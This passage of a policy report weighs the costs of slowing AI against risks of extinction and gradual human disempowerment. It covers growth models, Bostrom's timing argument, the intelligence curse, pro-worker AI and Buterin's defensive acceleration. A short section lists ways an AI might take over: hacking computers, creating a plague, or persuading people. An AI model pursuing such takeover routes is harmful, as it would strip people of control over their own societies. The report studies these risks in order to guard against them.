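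Curvature matters so much because it determines whether wellbeing has an upper limit. With risk aversion of 2, utility is 7 − 1/c, which is 6 today and can never exceed 7. Even infinite wealth would therefore make life only a sixth better, while extinction would take away all of it. Logarithmic utility has no upper limit, so enough wealth can outweigh almost any risk short of certain death.

The result is just as sensitive to the hazard rate. If the annual risk is 2%, the right side of the rule falls to five, which is below six, so society should not use AI at all. Jones describes both rates as "completely made up". He chose 10% growth to give AI the benefit of the doubt, since the US economy has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years.

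Better medicine would justify a much larger risk than greater wealth would. In a second model, society faces a one-time risk of extinction when it adopts AI. With risk aversion of 2, the largest risk worth taking for 10% growth is 4.9%. If AI also halves the death rate, raising average lifespan from 100 to 200 years, the acceptable risk rises to 29%. The ceiling on the value of consumption doesn't limit the value of longer lives. The model therefore supports Andreessen's argument about cures much more than his argument about prosperity.

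Jones notes that spending on AI safety might lower the risk, so it could be best to wait until the risk can't be lowered any further. Tom Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* includes the possibility that a pause lowers the risk. Houlden corrected an error in the code in August 2025, and in the new results a pause is best in some cases.

### Slow adoption as a way of learning

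Extinction is an imperfect stand-in for a loss of influence, which people would survive. The model in Acemoglu and Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024) is a closer match. It concerns how quickly different sectors should adopt a new technology that may turn out to have very harmful uses, with harms such as mass unemployment and disinformation that damages democracy. In the model, some sectors will be unable to stop using the technology if the disaster comes. They suggest, for instance, that schools might be unable to give up language models even after learning that the models harmed pupils.

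In their numerical example, there is a 20% chance that a disaster will ever happen. If one does, it arrives after 20 years on average, and half the sectors using the technology by then cannot stop using it. The damage ranges from one to five times what a sector produces. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely, and by Bayes' rule the 20% falls to about 8% after 20 years without one. The best policy is therefore to start with the sectors where misuse would do least harm and let the others follow as confidence grows. Full adoption takes about 40 years if output from the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%.

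In the model, a more productive technology should spread more slowly, partly because it does more damage when someone misuses it. Fast growth also makes the distant future more valuable, so a short delay sacrifices a smaller share of the total benefit. This holds only where the potential damage exceeds the benefit. Where the damage is small, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

Private firms adopt new technology too quickly because they bear only part of the harm. A social media company, for example, may profit from disinformation that is disastrous for democracy. A separate tax for each sector could correct this, but regulators would need to know a great deal about every sector. Acemoglu and Lensman also consider a "regulatory sandbox", which lets low-risk sectors adopt the technology freely and makes high-risk ones wait until a fixed date. Under such a rule, a government could keep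 AI from making decisions in courts while letting laboratories use it freely.

The model assumes that everyone can see a disaster when it happens, which fits gradual disempowerment badly. If people lose influence while wages are still rising, 20 years without a visible disaster are little reassurance, and caution should last longer. People also learn little from waiting unless somebody measures what is being lost, so a delay might be much less useful without the statistics that Kulveit and colleagues want. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that people may learn to use a technology safely by using it, which would favour early experiments in a few sectors. They add that if regulation can prevent misuse, faster adoption may be best.

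They are also much less optimistic than Jones about growth. Drawing on a published forecast, they assume that AI adds either 0.6 or 1.8 percentage points to annual growth. Under Jones's rule, AI that raises growth to 10% is worth starting to use if the annual risk of extinction is below about 1.7%. If it brings only 1.8% growth, the risk must be below 0.3%.

### Bostrom on moving fast, then pausing

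The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will die without it. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) considers only the interests of people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence could keep them as healthy as 20-year-olds, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. On those figures, building it immediately would raise their life expectancy even with a 97% chance of killing everyone, because a 3% chance of 1,400 years averages 42 years. If superintelligence extended their remaining lifespan only to 60 years, building it would raise life expectancy only if the risk were below one in three.

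The practical choice is between launching now and launching later, so Bostrom adds safety research that reduces the danger over time. Unless the initial risk is very high and research is slow, the best delay is usually less than ten years. Very fast safety progress favours an early launch because the risk soon becomes small, and very slow progress does too because waiting achieves little. He also expects researchers to learn most once they have the finished system to examine. In many versions of the model, the best policy is therefore to develop the system quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Regular safety tests improve on a fixed delay, but only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

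A pause at that point may come too late to prevent gradual disempowerment, as Kulveit argued about waiting for superintelligence, and a few months is too short for institutional reform. Safety tests can show whether a system obeys its developers, but not what a government will do once it no longer needs its citizens. Bostrom's large benefits also depend on who controls the technology. Treatments that could give everyone 1,400 years of life would do so only if whoever controlled them chose to provide them, and people without influence would have little say in that decision.

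Bostrom warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good. If governments exempted national security, AI work would shift to the armed forces, with less democratic oversight and a greater danger of coups. A temporary pause might also become permanent, or enforcing it might require a totalitarian degree of control. For gradual disempowerment, the military exemption is especially worrying because it would encourage armies to automate early.

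The pseudonymous writer wolajacy (2026) also fears a permanent halt, arguing in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* that AI progress depends on the momentum of investment, which would be hard to restart once a pause had frightened investors. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks the risk of a permanent halt is low because people are unlikely to forget about something so useful. Neither offers a precedent that would settle the matter. But the concern applies to stopping development, and a rule that reserves certain decisions for people would leave most investment in AI intact. Amodei's opposition to a pause also rests partly on AI's "great benefits", in a passage that Lifland quotes and disputes.

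Bostrom's framework in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* leaves out future generations, who would also inherit any permanent loss of influence. According to a reply defending the paper in an online discussion, Bostrom would not endorse this standpoint all things considered, but regards it as one possible part of a more plausible view.

### A break-even estimate

A simpler calculation, made for this report, shows how much a delay must reduce the risk from AI to save lives on balance. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 60 million a year, or roughly 0.75% of humanity. Suppose that AI would end all death on the day of its launch, unless it killed everyone. A one-year delay would then have to reduce the chance that AI kills everyone by more than 0.75 percentage points, for example from 10% to 9%, to make up for the people who died during that year.

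This is the assumption most favourable to acceleration. If AI prevented only a tenth of deaths, the threshold would fall to 0.075 points, and counting future generations would lower it further. A longer delay would have to reduce the risk by more, about seven points for ten years under the original assumption. Nobody can reliably measure such changes in risk, but the calculation shows that 60 million deaths a year are not enough to rule out a delay.

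The threshold is higher when the danger is a loss of influence, because people would still be alive. Someone who considered permanent disempowerment a tenth as bad as death would need a one-year delay to reduce its probability by 7.5 percentage points. Someone who considered it half as bad as death would need a reduction of only 1.5 points. Davidson's illustrative comparison in the previous section implied a 2% chance that all humans would lose power to aligned AI. Even if a delay removed that danger completely, the one-tenth weight would justify waiting only about three months. The more likely outcome, in which most people lose power to a few, would justify a longer delay. So would absolute disempowerment, since some people would die of it.

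### Which kinds of delay would cost lives

All these calculations count the full loss of cures against any kind of delay. That is reasonable for a halt in development, because the next general-purpose model might help a chemist design drugs as well as help a ministry replace its staff. But Jones's model includes only one decision, how long to use AI, so it can't be used to study limits on the ministry that leave the chemist free. Disempowerment depends on which decisions people hand over to AI. A law that kept ministers, judges and military commanders in charge of their own decisions would not stop a laboratory from using the best available model to search for a cancer drug. The law's main drawback would be slower or worse government wherever AI would have made better decisions.

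Limits on automating the wider economy are harder to separate from medical progress. Barnett and colleagues expect the great age of invention to come from fully automating the industries that support innovation, which include far more than laboratories. If they are right, a rule that kept people employed in factories and engineering firms would delay some cures. A government worried about its citizens' bargaining power would then face a trade-off that it wouldn't face if it only kept AI from sentencing criminals.

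Clinical testing also determines how soon patients benefit. Bostrom himself doubts that AI approaching human level would reduce death rates quickly, because many treatments must go through long trials and then reach patients around the world. Slowing AI would still delay treatment, since a drug discovered a year later will normally reach patients a year later. But if AI proposes more drugs than hospitals can test, the extra candidates will have to wait, and slightly slower invention will cause few additional deaths. Governments could then save more people by funding trials and speeding up patient recruitment than by hurrying the next model, and neither funding nor recruitment requires them to let AI govern.

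## Spreading, steering or defending instead of slowing

If delaying AI has serious downsides, it may be better to change who controls it, or what people build it to do, than to slow it down. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine want to put AI in the hands of individuals. The economists Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson want it to create work for people. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants to speed up technologies that protect people. Each plan would slow some uses of AI, but none is a general slowdown.

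### The intelligence curse

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares a future state funded by AI with today's oil-funded states, a precedent Kulveit and colleagues also used. A government with enough oil needs only the people who get the oil to port, so it has little financial reason to fund schools or keep its courts honest. Countries rich in natural resources tend to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies, a pattern economists call the resource curse.

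Drago and Laine expect AI to have a similar effect on a larger scale. A state could collect most of its revenue from AI companies and the firms that use their systems, and it would gain nothing from teaching a child to do work that a machine does more cheaply. Oil also runs out, and oil states still need human soldiers and officials, whom AI could replace.

Drago and Laine also offer a warning sign that statisticians can already track, a rise in the share of government revenue that comes from corporate taxes. In 2022, that share averaged 11.5% across members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil supplies about 30% of government revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. If other countries came to rely on AI companies for revenue as these two rely on oil, Drago and Laine would conclude that the curse was taking hold. The sign isn't conclusive, since the corporate tax share would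 also rise if companies with large human workforces had several good years.

Oil money alone does not determine how a government treats its people. Drago and Laine cite work by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog on Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which had similar resource income per person and had each been under one autocrat since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births to 9, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog find that autocrats build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would protect anyone in an automated autocracy, where AI could detect plots early and drones could defeat an uprising.

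Norway is the hopeful case, with an oil fund worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person, and the second-highest rank in the world on the Human Development Index. Drago and Laine attribute this to the stable democracy, honest officials and working courts that Norway already had when it found oil. They also cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already strongly democratic did not. This suggests that a democracy could survive AI wealth if its institutions were already sound.

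But Norway is a weaker test than it looks, because its state still needs its citizens. If oil supplies 30% of revenue, the state must raise the other 70% elsewhere, much of it from people who work, and it needs Norwegians to staff its ministries and army. Although Norway shows that a democracy can manage a windfall, there is no example yet of a democracy lasting after the state stopped needing its citizens.

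Norway also took its time extracting its oil. A 1974 government report to parliament recommended a moderate pace, to limit the disruption to the rest of society. Norway could wait because oil left under its seabed stays there, and no rival can pump it first. A country that postpones automation can't be sure the gains will still be available later, because rivals may automate first.

### Whether spreading AI protects people

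Drago and Laine call the three parts of their plan avert, diffuse and democratise. Averting means using technology to prevent AI-enabled catastrophes. Companies that make DNA would screen orders for dangerous sequences, cities would monitor wastewater for new pathogens, and AI would rewrite old, insecure software. Governments would fund this through crash programmes modelled on the American one for COVID-19 vaccines.

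Developers would diffuse AI by building tools that need a human operator, and models that people can tune to their own knowledge and run on hardware they control. Later, each person might have AI agents that earn income for them. Legislatures would democratise institutions by reforming campaign finance, speeding up the courts and preparing public funds that own shares in highly automated companies and pay citizens a dividend. The programme also includes AI delegates, an idea from the 2025 paper.

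Drago and Laine reject a pause because they think enforcing it would concentrate too much power. They point to the campaign group PauseAI, which wants a global body to control the training of any model with more than a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Even GPT-2, from 2019, would exceed that limit. PauseAI concedes that centralising AI might make a takeover more dangerous. Drago and Laine want to make AI-enabled disasters less likely because they expect governments to demand such powers after one and then keep them.

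This objection is serious against a world authority over AI development but weak against limits on delegation. A national court could enforce a ban on AIs serving as company directors without controlling anyone's training runs. Drago and Laine propose such a ban, and would also bar AI from owning assets or shares. They want people to remain economically necessary for as long as possible, partly because voters could not respond in time if full automation arrived within one election cycle. In effect, they want to slow the replacement of people by building different products.

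Spreading AI could instead speed up that replacement. Suppose ten bookkeepers each get a tool that lets them handle ten times as many accounts. If cheaper bookkeeping doubles demand, their clients need only two of them. Drago and Laine worry about AI that costs around $20,000 a year, which is cheap enough for a company to replace an employee but too expensive for most individuals. They want open models, which anyone can download, to push the price down. A lower price would help individuals, but it would also let more employers replace their staff.

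Drago and Laine answer that some knowledge is local and private. A model tuned to a builder's 20 years of experience in one town is worth paying for if nobody else can copy it, so they want people to control their own data. This would preserve people's bargaining power only while such knowledge stayed scarce, and a general model might learn enough from other builders to do without it. Drago co-founded Workshop Labs to build models aligned to individual users, and it has since joined the AI company Thinking Machines, according to *Luke Drago*, a profile by the research training programme MATS. Drago and Laine accept that such tools are not a permanent solution and may widen income gaps by favouring the most talented.

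Diffusion may do more for citizens' political power than for their wages. Citizens with capable AI could trace which companies had lobbied for a bill, or negotiate as a group, even if no employer needed them. But the state would still have to let them have that AI, and Duvenaud doubts that it would.

### Steering AI towards new work

The economists Acemoglu and Johnson argued in their 2023 book *Power and Progress* that new technology enriches workers only when it creates tasks that employers need people for and workers are strong enough to claim a share of the gains. In early industrial Britain, textile machines raised output for decades while wages barely moved. Later, railways and other industries created many new kinds of job, and trade unions helped to raise pay.

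*Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) applies this argument to AI. It calls a technology pro-worker if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable. Of the five kinds of technological change it distinguishes, only the creation of new tasks reliably does this. Automation replaces workers, and technology that makes workers or machines more productive can reduce the demand for labour, as happened with the bookkeepers. AI that lets a novice do an expert's job helps the novice but makes the expert's skill less scarce. By contrast, a tool that helped nurses provide complex treatment in patients' homes could create work that few nurses do today.

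Acemoglu and colleagues expect the market to produce too little AI of this kind. Developers and their customers often profit more from cutting labour costs, past investment in automation encourages more of it, and much of the industry sees automation as the goal. Their remedies include public investment in AI for health care and education, tax reform, competition policy and legal protection for workers' expertise. *Power and Progress* also calls for a stronger voice for workers.

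Several of these measures would slow particular uses of AI. US tax law treats spending on software and equipment more favourably than spending on wages. If Congress removed that advantage, firms would have less reason to automate jobs that a machine does only slightly more cheaply. Rights over expertise would let translators, for example, refuse to have their work used to train a replacement, or charge for it. Worker voice can also slow some uses. The contract that ended the 2023 Hollywood writers' strike bars studios from requiring writers to use AI.

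The economist Joshua Gans writes in *WTF is pro-worker AI* that he doesn't know what pro-worker AI is and, after reading the paper, is not sure anyone does. The definition works well enough for past technologies, but it is hard to apply to a general-purpose model, which may help paralegals take on harder cases at one firm and replace them at another. An official handing out subsidies would have to guess which effect would be more common. Tax reform and bargaining rights avoid this difficulty because nobody has to classify the product in advance.

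Evidence on whether AI is already replacing people is mixed. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) analysed payroll records for millions of US workers up to June 2026 and found no widespread job losses. But among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment in occupations exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed ones. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. The 19% measures the gap between the two groups of occupations, not the number of jobs lost. If employment in the less exposed occupations had grown by 10%, for example, employment in the exposed ones would have fallen by about 11%.

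The gap was 16% in the 2025 version of the study. In *Looking for the Ladder* (Economic Innovation Group), Iscenko and Millet (2026) doubt that AI caused it and blame the steep rise in US interest rates. But the Federal Reserve began cutting rates in September 2024, and the gap has widened since the 2025 study, so interest rates look less convincing as the whole explanation.

The gap for young workers resembles the start of what Drago and Laine call pyramid replacement, in which companies stop hiring juniors before they dismiss anyone. They predicted that the losses would then move up to experienced staff, but that shift does not yet appear in the payroll records. Even if the losses stop at entry level, they make steering harder, because juniors usually gain expertise by doing entry-level work.

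Steering faces a deeper problem if AI can do the new tasks too. Suppose people do 60 of the tasks in an economy. Each year machines take over three of them, and inventors create three new tasks that only people can do, so people still have 60. If AI can instead do two of every three new tasks from the start, people lose a net two tasks a year and have none left after 30 years. Keeping the number at 60 would require inventors to create nine new tasks a year instead of three, or automation to slow to one task a year.

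If AI could do every new task, inventing more tasks would not help. People would keep only the work that the law reserved for them or that customers wanted a human to do. Steering can therefore work without much slowing while AI still has important weaknesses, but as those weaknesses disappear, it depends increasingly on limits on delegating work to AI.

### Defensive acceleration

Buterin (2023), in *My techno-optimism*, responded to Andreessen's manifesto by arguing that the direction of technology matters as well as its speed, and that profit-seeking alone will not lead to the best direction. He calls his alternative d/acc, for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. It means prioritising technologies that make it easier to protect people than to attack them, without giving more power to a central authority.

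Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, illustrates the idea with an imagined pandemic in 2042. Air filters are already common, and pocket testers can detect the new virus within days. About 60% of people follow the basic advice to wear a mask when a tester finds the virus and stay at home if infected, which is enough to make the outbreak shrink.

In cybersecurity, he favours software that programmers can mathematically prove correct. His examples for information include Community Notes, which adds corrections to social media posts when users across the political spectrum approve them. For collective decisions, he recommends Pol.is, a tool that helps opposing groups find points of agreement, and prediction markets, where people bet on future events.

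Buterin rejects a general slowdown of technology because it would give up large benefits and reward whoever cheats. He accepts that restraint has worked in some cases, such as nuclear non-proliferation, but doesn't think it can work forever. The objection he found most compelling came from AI safety researchers, who warned that human-level AI could be three years away and superintelligence three years after that. If so, there may not be time to build the defences. In response, he proposed two measures that would slow AI.

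He would start with legal liability for the damage that AI causes. He prefers to hold users liable, though he would also consider holding liable the companies that develop AI or offer it as a service. User liability favours tools that respond to a person over systems that act alone. A bank that had to pay for its AI agent's mistakes would hesitate to leave the agent unsupervised, so liability would slow delegation. But liability works only when someone can sue over damage, and a gradual loss of influence might give nobody a claim.

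If liability were not enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years. Industrial AI chips would contain a component that shut them down unless they received weekly signatures from three international bodies. The signatures would apply to every chip or none, making it hard for a government to exempt its army. The scheme would not affect consumer devices. He regards it as a stopgap, because a task that needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years.

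A critic called the plan naive unless it was backed by military enforcement. Coinlive reports that Buterin agreed the task was daunting but said almost every proposal for dealing with powerful AI is difficult. The plan also creates some of the central power that d/acc is meant to avoid. All three bodies must sign, so any one of them could shut down most of the world's AI by refusing.

Such a cut would restrict deployment as well as development, because running AI models takes computing power too. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose slowing only development. Companies would disclose how they use their computing power, auditors would check the figures, and the companies would shift capacity away from improving their models. In one example, the share used to make models more capable falls from 64% to 19%, while the share used to serve customers rises from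 19% to 51%. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an explosion of AI self-improvement by a year. But this could worsen gradual disempowerment, because companies would have more than two and a half times as much computing power for serving customers, some of whom would use it to replace people.

### Defence when nobody attacks

Buterin considers three ways AI might take over: hacking computers, creating a plague, or persuading people to trust it or to distrust one another. Gradual disempowerment requires none of these, and d/acc, like Narayanan and Kapoor's plans for resilience, is weak against threats that have no attacker. If a minister signs whatever the model drafts, better information might show her what she is giving up, but it would not remove her reasons for signing.

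Buterin wrote in 2023 that even friendly superintelligent AI would probably leave humans as something like pets, because societies that let machines decide would outperform those that insisted on human control. He proposes building AI as a tool rather than an autonomous agent, and eventually connecting human brains to machines closely enough for people to keep up. ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates* (2026) quotes his warning in February against "lengthening the feedback distance" between humans and AI.

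That principle addresses willing delegation, but d/acc gives a company little reason to follow it when an autonomous agent is cheaper. *Reply to Vitalik on d/acc*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the approach needs people to keep approving of the right technologies for generations, even though incentives often shape what a culture approves of. Taxes or legal limits could change those incentives, but they would also slow delegation.

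Defence can still help indirectly, because a government has less excuse to take emergency control of AI if its society can withstand pandemics and cyberattacks. Drago and Laine adopt many of Buterin's ideas for this reason. Buterin's main worry remains concentrated control. In December 2026, EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* reported his criticism of a plan for a supposedly safe company to seek a decisive lead. He wants open access to models, distributed defences and international oversight instead.

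People who worry about central control may prefer a slowdown. In nine small Twitter polls in 2023, Buterin asked whether people would rather have one group monopolise advanced AI or have it delayed by ten years for everyone. A majority chose the delay every time, though the respondents were not a representative sample.

The table compares what the three proposals would do in practice.

| Proposal | Speeds up | Slows down | Leaves alone |
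|---|---|---|---|
| Drago and Laine: spread AI to individuals | Personal AI tools, defences and institutional reform | Replacement of workers; AI ownership and AI executives | Training of more capable models |
| Acemoglu and colleagues: steer AI towards new work | AI that creates tasks for people | Automation that saves little money or uses workers' expertise without permission | Training of more capable models; most delegation in government |
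| Buterin: defend without central control | Protection against disease, hacking and manipulation; tools for collective decisions | Uses that carry legal liability; in an emergency, most large-scale AI | Willing delegation that causes no damage to sue over |
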